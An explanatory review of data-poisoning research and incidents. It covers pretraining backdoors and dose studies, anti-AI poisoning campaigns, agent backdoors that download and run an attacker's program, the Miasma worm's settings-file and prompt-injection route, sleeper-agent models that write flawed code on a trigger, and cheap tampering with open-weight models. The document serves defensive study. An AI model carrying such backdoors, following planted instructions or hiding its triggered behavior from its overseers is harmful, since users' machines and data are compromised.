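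Attackers can extract more when they target a particular kind of record. *Teach LLMs to Phish* (Panda, 2024) reports that an outsider who adds a few dozen harmless-looking sentences to the training data can extract personal details such as card numbers at least 10% of the time, and sometimes 50%. Al Mamun and colleagues extracted up to 86% of a set of invented secrets, such as Social Security numbers, by adding data alone, compared with at most 15% without poisoning. Their attacker had to know the format of the records in advance, and they trained the models for 20 passes through the data, four times as many as in Zhang and colleagues' main experiments. Differential privacy blocked direct extraction here too, but the researchers could still identify the secrets if the system revealed the probability the model assigned to each candidate.

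These experiments show that an outsider can increase leaks by contributing data. To match the publisher's attack, an outsider with no way into the company's dataset would have to plant the reciting habit through the public web. The poisoned text would need to get through a reputable developer's filters and teach the model the habit during pretraining. The habit would then have to last through the developer's post-training and the company's fine-tuning, and still let the attacker recover much more than ordinary extraction does. A convincing experiment would test all of these steps on one model, with a realistic number of questions to the chatbot and a company that trains only on the answers.

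## Making a model fail for everyone

Some attackers only want a language model to stop working properly. A publisher may want chatbots to fail when given its articles, so that they can't summarize them for free. An activist may want to damage every model that trains on scraped text, which programs called crawlers copy from the web. Researchers have made models fail on chosen content in experiments. Campaigners are trying to damage models more generally through the real web, so far with little sign of success.

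### Four goals in one experiment

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, studied what an outsider could do by controlling a small share of a model's pretraining data. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiments, 0.1% of this text was poisoned. They then gave the models ordinary post-training on clean data. They tested four attack goals, each in a separate set of models.

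The most successful attack made the model write nonsense whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. After post-training, the poisoned models did this for up to 100% of triggered prompts. Without the trigger, they wrote nonsense no more often than clean models. The attack still worked when the poison made up only 0.001% of the training data.

A different trigger made the model repeat the conversation so far, which could expose a company's system prompt or a private document. People can already attempt this without poisoning by using a carefully worded request. The backdoor did worse than such requests in the smallest model but better in the larger ones, especially when the attacker could try several times.

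The jailbreak failed, as the finished chatbots gave no more harmful answers than clean ones even with the trigger present. The models had never reliably learned the behavior, and the trigger often just made them incoherent, so the failure was not due to safety training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suspect that a model needs more examples to learn to answer harmful requests coherently than to learn to produce nonsense.

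The last attack used no trigger. It taught the models to favor one product over another, or to get a factual comparison wrong, and a consistent bias remained after post-training. The researchers measured which of two answers the model rated as more probable, though, and not what it would have written to a user. (The section on political slant and false facts returns to planted beliefs.)

An outsider probably could not control 0.1% of a training set. Zhang, Rando and colleagues thought it was possible. They had in mind a dataset that was 4.3% Wikipedia, and Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, which gives about 0.27% of the dataset. But Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at only 0.067% of the documents in a modern training set, so the same edits would reach about 0.004% of the documents. That is far below the 0.1% used in the main experiments,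 but still above the 0.001% that was enough to make models produce nonsense.

### Why the number of documents matters

Every model in that experiment trained on the same amount of text, so the results can't show whether an attacker needs a certain share of the data or a certain number of documents. This matters a lot for large models, which usually train on more text. If an attacker needs a certain share, using more data gives a developer some protection.

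*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Alexandra Souly and colleagues, distinguished between the two possibilities. The team trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, again to make the models produce nonsense after a trigger. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and variations in the amount of clean text. The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size.

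The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the largest. The last column of this table shows how many documents an attacker would have needed if the share had to stay at 0.0035%.

| Weights in the model | Training text | Share that 250 documents make up | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
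|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

If success had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, the attacker would have needed almost 22 times as many documents for the largest model as for the smallest. At the 0.1% share that earlier researchers assumed, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of this length.

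Both studies put the number of poisoned tokens needed for this simple backdoor somewhere between 100,000 and a million, so they agree more closely than their headline figures suggest. In the earlier study, the effect was clear at 0.001% of 100 billion tokens, which is a million tokens, but not at a tenth of that. Souly and colleagues failed with about 168,000 tokens and succeeded with 420,000.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the greater dilution of the poison. It probably also matters that clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so even 20 times as much of it includes almost nothing to contradict what the model learned from the poisoned documents.

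The number may not be constant in every setting. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes experiments that mixed gibberish or switched-language text into web text at set rates. A model's sensitivity to the poison depended on its size and how far its training had progressed.

### What later training does to the backdoor

Souly and colleagues tested whether training on clean text removes a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German after a trigger. They taught this behavior to a partly trained public model with 6.9 billion weights, then continued pretraining it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at different speeds in the three versions they compared, and they declined to draw conclusions about why. They didn't run this test on the nonsense backdoor.

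The number of poisoned examples again mattered most in fine-tuning experiments, which used a backdoor that made a model answer harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge the main gap in their study, which is that they never tested whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* credits both studies with showing that such backdoors survive, but only Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested this, on models trained on about 5% of the full dataset. Souly and colleagues also warn that more complicated behavior, such as an agent running harmful commands, might take more poisoned documents.

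No one has published such a test on a model near the current frontier either. Developers now train on trillions of tokens. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, 250 documents of this length would supply about one token in 24 million, which is a large extrapolation from one in 600,000. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that developers settle the question by planting harmless backdoors in their own large training runs and checking which ones survive.

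### Protecting one's own pages

Zhang, Rando and colleagues mention a use for the nonsense backdoor that isn't obviously malicious. A publisher could put the trigger on its pages, so that a chatbot opening one during a search would produce nothing useful.

The publisher has easier ways to get much the same result. It can block crawlers, or ask them to stay away through a file called robots.txt, though they can ignore the request. By July 2025, more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, *Anti-AI in the Wild*, 2026). The publisher can also take its content off the internet, an option that *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) calls draconian.

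The publisher could also hide an instruction in the page telling the model not to summarize it. This is prompt injection, which can work on an existing model, but only if the model follows the instruction. A trained backdoor doesn't depend on that, but it would have to enter the training data of every developer whose chatbot the publisher wanted to stop, and survive post-training. Even then, a developer who learned the trigger could delete it from pages before the model read them.

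The backdoor also wouldn't stop a chatbot from using what it learned about an article in training. If a user asks about the article without opening the page, the trigger isn't in the conversation, so the model answers normally. Blocking crawlers doesn't prevent this either once a developer has a copy. For a publisher who only wants to keep chatbots off its pages, poisoning takes more effort than blocking and adds little.

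### From altered images to Poison Fountain

People who want to damage models in general care about text across the whole web. The idea of using bad data against technology companies is older than chatbots. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) describes a proposal from Northwestern University researchers to treat the public's data as a bargaining chip. People could withhold it, as in a strike, or contribute meaningless or harmful data. One existing browser extension clicked on every ad its user saw so that Google couldn't tell what interested them.

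Artists took up the idea when companies began to train image generators on their work. Nightshade, a tool released in January 2024, makes small changes to a picture so that a person still sees a cat but a model learns features of a dog. A generator that trains on enough of these pictures may draw a dog when someone asks for a cat. Ben Zhao, the computer scientist behind Nightshade, told Communications of the ACM that he sees it as an aggressive form of copyright protection, which would make training on unlicensed images too risky.

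Nightshade's makers reported that, in laboratory tests, fewer than 100 poisoned images could corrupt what the image generator Stable Diffusion XL produced for a given prompt. People downloaded the tool 250,000 times in its first five days. But *Anti-AI in the Wild* also cites later work in which protections of this kind weakened once the people training a model adapted to them or processed the images first, for example by enlarging them.

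The best-known campaign against language models is Poison Fountain, which drew press attention in January 2026. It supplies website owners with faulty text and code to serve to AI crawlers. Its organizers regard machine intelligence as a threat to the human species and, as Futurism reported, write on their website that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An unnamed insider said that the project's members work for major US AI companies and that regulation can't stop a technology that has already spread worldwide. According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, the project was inspired by research in which small amounts of poisoned data were enough to affect a model.

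Members of r/poisonai, a more playful Reddit forum also from January 2026, post absurd false news for AI systems to pick up. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* says the forum has 45,000 members and aims to show how readily AI systems present false claims as fact. A Reddit spokesperson said in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) that Reddit has taken no action against the forum because the posts are clearly satire.

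Despite the publicity, poisoning is a minor part of the opposition to AI. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched more than 930,000 Reddit posts and found 3,312 about concrete actions or tools against AI. Of these, 4.6% concerned data poisoning, not counting Nightshade, which they grouped with other tools that alter images. The developer of Poison Fountain had written more than half of the posts in its forum.

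### Whether any of it has damaged a model

The campaigns' most famous success came in June 2026, when the search engine DuckDuckGo gave an AI-generated answer saying that Donald Trump had died of rabies caught from his vice president, a story that r/poisonai had spread. AdNews wrote that DuckDuckGo's model "absorbed" the story, which suggests that the model had learned it, but this was not an attack on training.

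The timing makes it very unlikely that the hoax was in the models' training data. The hoax claimed that Trump died on June 7, and *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) reported the answer on June 25. DuckDuckGo was using finished models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*, the answer cited a fake news article, and DuckDuckGo fixed the result and said that someone had deliberately tricked its search assistant. This was retrieval poisoning, which affected one product for a short time and did not change the models.

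*Anti-AI in the Wild* provides better evidence. It searched Common Crawl, the public web archive, for text from eight public addresses that Reddit users had named as serving the campaigns' output. Between January and June 2026, the archive stored 564 different documents from three of these addresses. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain. The rest came from two "tarpits", which trap crawlers in endless mazes of generated pages, mainly to waste their time. The tools' own developers ran all three addresses, and the archive contained nothing from the one independent copy of Poison Fountain on the list.

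One tarpit page, captured in early 2025, had also reached FineWeb, a public dataset used for pretraining, so this material can get into a training set. But the researchers' main findings do not include any effect on a trained model.

Fourteen documents is far fewer than even the 100 with which Souly and colleagues failed to plant a simple backdoor. The number in training sets may be much higher, since AI companies run their own crawlers and don't publish what these collect. But whatever the number, comparing it with 250 documents makes the campaign look more effective than it is, because the documents in that experiment all taught one response to one trigger. Poison Fountain produces different text with different mistakes on nearly every request, and a model trained on a false statement about a programming tool will usually be trained on many more correct ones.

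The backdoor experiments suggest that a model can be trained on a lot of bad text without getting worse overall. In the earlier study, models trained with 0.1% poison, about 100 million tokens, still wrote normally when the trigger was absent. This isn't a direct test of general damage, because the trigger marked when to produce nonsense, and scattered errors come with no such signal. Still, a few hundred documents among trillions of tokens seem very unlikely to make a model noticeably worse for everyone.

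### Filtering and harm to other people

Critics of the campaigns usually reply that developers will filter out the bad text, as TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues. Many in the campaigners' audience agree. Among Reddit threads with testable claims about these tools, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 16 in which users expected filters to remove the output and 11 in which they expected it to get through.

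The critics' own tests support their case less than one might expect. They examined 322 samples from Poison Fountain by hand and found at least one error, such as broken logic or an invented fact, in 68%. They then ran its code through a reproduction of the filters used for StarCoder2, an open model for programming. The filters kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code. Filters of this type assess a document's form, not its correctness.

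This doesn't mean that 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code is getting into models, because StarCoder2 takes its code from public repositories, not from web pages of the kind Poison Fountain serves. The large AI companies also have private filters that outsiders can't test. They could use a language model to look for mistakes, but the six models tested agreed only weakly to moderately with human reviewers. Filtering therefore protects models less completely than critics assume, but the campaign's main obstacle for now is getting far more text in front of crawlers.

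The other common objection is that the damage would fall on the wrong people. TechRadar raises this concern about AI systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often rely on narrower datasets and fewer security checks than the big chatbots. Someone who poisoned a small medical dataset could do real harm, but feeding random errors to web crawlers is a much less direct way to cause it.

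The contamination that researchers have confirmed is in two public datasets, Common Crawl and FineWeb. A university group or a small company may have to rely on such datasets, while a large developer can afford to build and clean its own. If the poison worked, it might hurt smaller developers more than the companies that the campaigners oppose.

Supporters of poisoning think some harm is justified. *In the face of rampant AI is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026), an essay that the technology site Stuff republished from The Conversation, compares poisoning with the Alabama bus boycott after Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat. It also compares it with hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls and workers breaking farm machinery. The boycott is a weaker comparison because the boycotters withheld their own business, which is more like blocking a crawler than poisoning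 its data. Salting the sugar is a better comparison, but it also shows why poisoning is hard to justify, since the salt affects the hotel's guests much as a poisoned model affects its users.

### Damage that no other route can cause

An outsider who wants to make models worse for all their users has no real substitute for poisoning. Planted pages and hidden instructions affect only the conversations in which a model reads them. Flooding a chatbot's servers with traffic would stop it for everyone, but only until the traffic ended. Blocking crawlers keeps some text out of future models' training data but doesn't harm any model. Only someone with inside access could damage the weights directly.

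Poisoning can only damage a model that later trains on the poisoned data. The campaigns tend to obscure this limit. Models that have finished training are unaffected, and so is text that a developer copied before the poison appeared, so a developer with a clean archive from 2024 can keep using it. Similarly, an artist who alters pictures today doesn't change the unaltered copies that companies already hold.

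Poisoning is therefore necessary for this goal, but nobody has shown that a campaign of volunteers could make it sufficient.

### Whether the threat of damage is enough

Some people who spread poison don't need it to damage anything. Zhao's stated aim for Nightshade is to make companies license images or leave them alone. A company would have reason to do so if

c + p × D > V

where V is what the scraped material is worth to the company beyond what it could get with permission, c is the cost of checking it for poison, p is the chance that some poison gets through and works, and D is the damage if it does. The company has to act on its own estimates of p and D. A convincing laboratory result can raise those estimates without anyone harming a deployed model, and even a weak threat adds to the cost of checking.

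Filtering also affects the two groups differently. An artist succeeds if a company detects the altered pictures and discards them, because the company then isn't training on them. The artist fails only if the company can clean the pictures and use them anyway, so the later work on weakening these protections is very important. Poison Fountain is meant to inflict damage, so it fails if a company detects and discards its text.

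An attack works best if the developer never notices it, but secrecy makes a deterrent less effective, because people need to know that a site may contain poison. Poison Fountain recruits website owners in public and announces new versions on Reddit, where AI companies can also read about them, so its approach suits a protest better than sabotage.

It is hard to tell whether the threat has deterred anyone. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that AI companies are running out of natural data and will accept some poison to get text written by people. In terms of the inequality, he thinks V is high. If so, threats alone may not be enough, and a documented case of a commercial model failing because of scraped poison would probably do more to change companies' behavior than any number of downloads. Many website owners have instead set rules against AI crawlers. Between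 2023 and 2024, such rules made more than 28% of the most actively maintained and important sources in C4, another public training dataset, fully off limits to them.

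## Hidden commands in AI agents

An AI agent acts through tools, so it can run commands and edit files on the user's computer. An attacker who planted a command in an agent wouldn't need anyone to believe or copy what the model wrote, whereas a poisoned chatbot can only write bad text, which its user may notice and ignore. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* investigates whether an outsider could plant such a command just by getting text into a model's pretraining data.

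### Training poisoned agents from scratch

The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, each on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset. Poison made up at most 0.1% of this text, or roughly half a million documents. The imagined attacker had no other access and knew nothing about the model's design, its later training, or the instructions it would receive in use.

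Post-training turned each model into a command-line agent, which translates plain-language requests into computer commands. The team first trained it on about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them command-line tasks. They then trained it to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones, and finally rewarded it for solving 200 tasks that a program could check. All of this data was clean. Earlier studies of pretraining had planted only behaviors that affect the text a model writes, such as producing nonsense. In this study, the planted behavior had to last while the model learned a new skill, and then appear when the model used that skill.

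The behavior was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server, which is called remote code execution. This is about the worst thing an agent can do to its user, because the program can usually do whatever the user can. The attacker can also replace the program later without changing the model.

The team compared two kinds of trigger. A rare trigger is a string of characters that doesn't occur in ordinary text, so the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read it. A natural trigger is something already present on the target's computers. For the natural trigger, the team used a type of file path that a user might mention in a normal request.

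### How often the agents issued the command

The table gives success rates at the end of post-training, averaged over three training runs, for the stronger of two versions of the attack.

| Weights in the model | Natural trigger, at least one hit in 32 tries | Natural trigger, single try | Rare trigger, at least one hit in 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
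| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figure of 92.7% is the share of requests for which at least one of the largest agent's 32 answers to the request contained the command. About half of the individual answers contained it. With the rare trigger, fewer than one in fifty did.

The researchers defend the 32-try measure by arguing that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times, with many users, and that the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable if the attacker would accept any victim, but the single-try rate is the right measure of the risk to one user making one request. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), warned readers not to take 92.7% as the chance that an agent runs malicious code on a given occasion.

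The two measures together also show that the rare trigger worked much more often on some requests than on others. If every request had carried the same 1.8% chance, 32 tries would have produced at least one hit on about 44% of requests. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the hits must have been concentrated in a small set of requests. On those, the agent issued the command perhaps one time in six, and on most of the others the trigger had no effect.

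Neither measure counts completed attacks, because the test checked whether the command appeared in the agent's answer but didn't run it. Another AI model judged a sample of these commands and rated 98.5% of those from the natural trigger and 93.7% of those from the rare trigger as working as written.

Results also differed a lot between training runs. With the natural trigger, the three runs of the middle-sized model ended between 24.4% and 83.5% on the 32-try measure. The largest model varied less, from 87.9% to 96.7%.

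Post-training made the backdoor more visible. Right after pretraining, the largest model averaged 30.2% with the natural trigger, and the first stage of post-training raised this to 92.0%. According to the researchers, the raw model couldn't act on what it had learned because it didn't yet know the format of a conversation with a user. The two later stages barely changed the rate. A developer who tested only the raw model could therefore badly underestimate the problem.

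### What the controls rule out

On 300 ordinary command-line requests with no trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in 0.0% of answers. When the trigger was removed from the rare-trigger requests or replaced with a harmless label, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of answers. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard tests, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model, so normal testing would not have warned the developer.

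The team also trained an unpoisoned model of each size, and none ever issued the command, with or without a trigger. Unpoisoned models had no way to learn the attacker's address, so this result was expected, but it does confirm that the test wasn't counting harmless commands by mistake.

The two triggers were tested on different kinds of requests, which weakens the comparison between them. The team tested the rare trigger on routine chores, after removing any that involved downloading or installing something. They tested the natural trigger on requests to set up software, where downloading a program is a normal step. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the requests rather than the trigger. The study also has no results for the same set-up requests without the file path. If the agent issued the command on many of those too, the backdoor would be less selective than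 it appears and much easier to find.

### How much poison an agent needs

The lowest dose with any effect was 0.0005% of the training text, or 2,500 documents. At that dose, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of requests containing the rare trigger. It did so in 0.07% of single tries, or roughly one answer in 1,400. The same requests without the trigger never produced the command, so the effect was probably real, but it comes from one training run. A run with 20 times as much poison had a slightly lower rate, 0.8% rather than 1.4%, which the researchers attributed to chance.

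The natural trigger, the more worrying of the two, has no demonstrated effect at such doses. The team tested it with 250 documents at all three model sizes and with 2,500 at the two smaller ones, and every agent ended at 0%. Nobody has tested the range between 2,500 documents and half a million. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents can make a model write nonsense, but that result doesn't carry over to commands, as they had warned it might not.

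This affects whether an outsider could carry out the attack. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, a planted web comment had about a 0.13% chance of reaching a training set. At that rate, placing half a million documents would take nearly 400 million comments. An attacker might find a better route than comments. But if success depends on the share of training text that is poisoned, attacking a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would take a hundred times as many documents.

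The researchers expect the problem to be at least as bad in the much larger models that companies sell, because success rose with size at the 0.1% dose. They are extrapolating from three small models, and some of their other runs don't fit the trend. When each model's training text contained 50,000 poisoned documents with the rare trigger, the attack had a 20.8% success rate on the middle-sized model but stayed below 1% on the smallest and largest. These were also single runs, so the differences may only reflect how noisy the attack is at low doses. The researchers also note that many developers now add a phase of training on carefully chosen text after pretraining, and that nobody knows how this affects a backdoor.

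### Placed triggers and prompt injection

After planting a backdoor with a rare trigger, an attacker still has to get the trigger into a web page, file or message that the agent will read. Anyone who can do that can also try prompt injection by putting an instruction in the same place.

Prompt injection already works well against coding agents. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) cites a study in which prompt injection made AI coding editors run malicious commands up to 84% of the time. That figure is a best case from different models and tasks, so it isn't directly comparable to the 1.8% for a rare trigger in a single try. Still, an attacker who can inject prompts would be giving up a working attack for one that requires a training run and then usually fails.

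The rare trigger may have an advantage over prompt injection because it contains no instruction. An attacker who injects an instruction has to state the goal in it, so a filter can look for it and a developer can train the model to refuse it. If developers get much better at stopping prompt injection, placing a trigger might become worth the effort.

With a natural trigger, the attacker doesn't need a way to deliver it, because the user supplies it by asking for help with files that were already there. The attacker may never have had access to the machine and doesn't have to know about the request. An outsider who can't get any text in front of a particular company's agents can't achieve the same result with any form of prompt injection. This is the strongest argument that hidden commands need poisoned training data.

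The attacker gives up control over when the command appears. Many people will encounter a common trigger, perhaps including the developer's own testers, and someone will soon notice an agent that contacts a strange server half the time. A trigger found only at one company attracts less attention but also has fewer chances to work. The attacker must also choose the server's address before training starts and still control that address when the agent is in use, which could be a year or more later.

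An outsider may also be able to reach the same company through the software it installs. Malware in a popular software package can check which computer it is on and stay inactive everywhere except at the target. This requires the company to install the package, just as poisoning requires it to use the poisoned model. So an attacker needs poisoning only against a target that is careful about outside software and text but trusts its agent.

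### Poison in the later stages

Attackers get more dependable results if they can tamper with the training that turns a model into an agent. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion weights to handle customer service or browse websites, and planted a backdoor that made the agents send confidential user information to an attacker's server. With a small number of poisoned examples, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, and the agents still did their normal tasks well. Four models designed to catch unsafe behavior failed to stop the attack, as did a method that inspects a model's weights.

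Boisvert and colleagues compared three attackers. One supplies training examples to the developer, and another publishes a backdoored model that the developer then fine-tunes on clean data. Both need a trusted position in the supply chain.

The remaining attacker controls only web pages or other material that an agent encounters while working. Developers often collect training examples by recording a strong model as it carries out tasks, then train a cheaper model on the recordings. If the strong model follows a prompt injection, the recording includes the malicious action, and the cheaper model learns it. Prompt injections poisoned 200 of 4,000 recordings in the customer service experiment and 1,242 of about 54,000 in the browsing experiment.

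This is an exception to the general rule that outsiders can't reach post-training data. It also blurs the line between poisoning and prompt injection, since an injection that works during data collection can become a lasting behavior in every copy of the finished agent. The attacker needs some luck, though, because the developer has to collect recordings in a place where the attacker has planted an injection, the strong model has to follow it, and the result has to go unnoticed in the data. The experimenters arranged the first of these conditions themselves. The deployed agent also has to encounter the trigger again. In these tests the trigger was in the material the agent reads, so the attacker would still need to place it there.

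Microsoft has examined similar risks for coding agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead to remote code execution.

Someone who publishes a model can give it a hidden command without poisoning its training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model, could add a hidden command to a capable agent. Microsoft also found that advanced agents could detect such edits by looking for anomalies in the weights. The company hasn't seen anyone use the technique in practice, according to Kobie's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (2026).

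### The Miasma worm

Real attackers have targeted coding agents without poisoning any training data. Miasma, a worm (a malicious program that spreads by itself), steals developers' login credentials and uses them to infect more software. On June 5, 2026, it reached Microsoft's code on GitHub, a site where programmers store their projects.

The security researcher Ashish Kurmi analyzed the attack the same day. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) explains that someone used a Microsoft contributor's compromised account to add five files to a repository. One was the malicious program. The other four were settings files for three AI coding tools and an ordinary code editor, each meant to start the program when a developer opened the project.

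Only one of the four settings in Miasma depended on a model obeying written instructions, though people sometimes describe it as an attack on AI agents' judgment. The other three used normal features that run a chosen command automatically, so no model had to be fooled. Miasma is therefore partly prompt injection, but mostly an exploitation of tools that trust the files in a project. Both methods let the attacker run a program on a developer's computer, as a hidden command in an agent would.

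Reports differ on how far the Miasma worm got inside Microsoft. The 73 in the title of *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* (Constantin, 2026) is the number of repositories that GitHub disabled. Kurmi documents the malicious change in only one of them. He puts the wider campaign at more than 113 infected repositories across dozens of accounts.

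The worm had also spread through packages, the ready-made software that programmers install. iThome's *Miasma蠕蟲原始碼外洩，供應鏈攻擊工具包現身GitHub* reports that on June 1 it infected 32 official packages from the software company Red Hat within 72 seconds. Two days later, a second wave hit 57 packages and released more than 286 malicious versions. By June 9, Miasma's source code had appeared on GitHub, so other attackers could copy the whole toolkit.

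### Reach, discovery and repair

Miasma could affect anyone who opened an infected project in any of several companies' tools. A backdoor is limited to models trained on the poisoned data, but it is present wherever those models are used, even by people who only work on their own private files. Miasma also spread from victim to victim, which a poisoned model can't do unless the program it downloads is itself a worm.

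Defenders found Miasma quickly, and GitHub disabled the 73 repositories within hours of the malicious change. In an earlier attack through the same contributor's account, on May 19, someone uploaded a malicious version of a Microsoft package at 16:19 UTC, and Microsoft confirmed at 18:04 that the bad versions were gone. Anyone who opened the files could see that something was wrong, but nobody can find a backdoor by reading a model's weights. The clean-prompt results suggest that a backdoor could go unnoticed in a product for months. But once the command appears, it is as easy to see as any other command, and it contains the attacker's address.

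Removing Miasma's files was simple. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* quotes Microsoft as saying it had restored all the repositories after review and notified a small number of customers. The shutdown caused trouble because one of the disabled repositories held a tool that many developers use to publish their software, and more than 20 of them reported that their systems had stopped working.

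The stolen credentials are harder to deal with. Kurmi advises anyone who opened an infected project to treat the computer as compromised and replace every password and access key on it. The attacker apparently could still use the account from the May attack 17 days later. Kurmi suggests that its credentials may never have been fully replaced, that the worm may have stolen new ones, or that the attacker may have used a different account and faked the name.

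Blocking the attacker's address is the quick repair for a poisoned agent, and it stops the known command for every user whose software receives the update. Only the developer can remove the behavior itself, by retraining the model or going back to an older one. Copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded will keep the backdoor. Users whose agents had already run the program would face the same clean-up as Miasma's victims.

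*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends checking an agent's commands before they run, for example by asking a person to approve risky ones, or limiting what the agent can reach. This works whether the command comes from poisoned training data or from a prompt injection, and it doesn't require anyone to know the trigger. It is particularly useful against natural triggers, because a developer can't strip ordinary file paths out of users' requests without making the agent useless. It would have done less against the Miasma worm, because three of the worm's four settings started the malicious program directly, without a command from the model that could be checked.

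## Security flaws planted in generated code

A coding assistant can do damage without running commands. If it writes a program with a security flaw and a company runs the program on its servers, an attacker who finds the flaw can break in months later. Unlike a hidden command, a planted flaw doesn't have to contain the attacker's address, and it looks like a mistake that any programmer or language model could have made.

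### Safe code one year, flawed code the next

The best-known experiment appears in *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave one year as the current date, and insecure code when it gave the following year. The title refers to spies who live normally until someone activates them.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behavior. Banerjee reports that it survived standard safety training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Microsoft reports that a range of methods failed. A likely reason is that safety training corrects bad behavior that appears during training, and a backdoored model behaves well until the trigger is present.

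The main limit of the experiment is that the researchers trained the model themselves. They chose the examples and faced no filters, so the result concerns how long a backdoor lasts once it is in a model, not whether an attacker could get it there. *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that they named data poisoning as one way a model might learn such behavior. Banerjee points out that the poisoned examples contain the trigger in plain text, so a filter might catch them.

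Larger models don't seem to be safer. *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning 23 open-weight models, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on poisoned datasets meant to teach behaviors including the sleeper agent's. The larger models were more susceptible. There has been some progress on removing backdoors since 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a method called targeted latent adversarial training, which interferes with a model's internal activity during training to bring out bad behavior and then trains the model against it. In the models tested, this made backdoors easier to remove even when the defender didn't know the trigger.

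### Retraining an open model for under $100

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, who lectures on security at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the code-scanning company Semgrep, planted a flaw in an open-weight model. It took her about an hour and cost less than $100.

In *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?*, Antipov (2026) first tested whether further training could change the style of the model's code. The model learned the new style quickly and kept using it even when she told it to go back. She then used ten training examples to teach it to write a vulnerability that could let an attacker run commands on the affected machine. Afterward, the model regularly wrote the flaw, even when given requests on unfamiliar subjects. She also found larger models easier to change than small ones.

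Paxton-Fear had complete control of the model because she was training her own copy. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) calls this poisoning, which is correct in a broad sense. But $100 is only the cost of making a tampered model. It doesn't cover getting anyone to use it, or indicate what an outsider would have to spend to put the same flaw into a model that OpenAI or Google trains.

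Others have tampered with coding models using similarly few resources. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, a blog post from early 2025, describes planting a reliable backdoor with fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports a more thorough test, in which Mada altered five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, using about $30 of computing. Each model was supposed to add a harmless extra line when it repaired code from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and to repair all other code normally.

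The five models added the line in all 613 tests on kernel code and in none of the 328 tests on other code. Most of the kernel tests used files that Mada had kept out of the training data, so the models had learned to recognize the project and hadn't just memorized its files. The repairs themselves were still correct.

The extra line was a fixed, visible marker, which is easier to teach than a subtle flaw that fits each program. Mada says an attacker could train a model to insert complex vulnerabilities, but he didn't test this. He also works for a company that sells security software for open-weight models.

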